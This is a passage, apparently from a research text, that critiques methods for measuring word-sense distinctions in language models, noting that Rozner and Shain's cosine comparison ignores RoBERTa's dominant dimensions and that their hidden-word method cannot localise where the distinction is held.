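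The cosines of these models' last layers therefore understate how well the models distinguish senses. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because Rozner and Shain used cosine without correcting for dominant dimensions. RoBERTa has such dimensions in almost every layer, and standardising its vectors might have narrowed the gap.

The method also can't show where a model holds the distinction, because the training changes weights throughout the network. And it measures something slightly different from the centroid tests. The models predict a hidden word, so the effect passes through the context, such as "quacks", not through the vector of a visible "duck". The method could therefore succeed even if the last layer held very little about the sense of the visible word.
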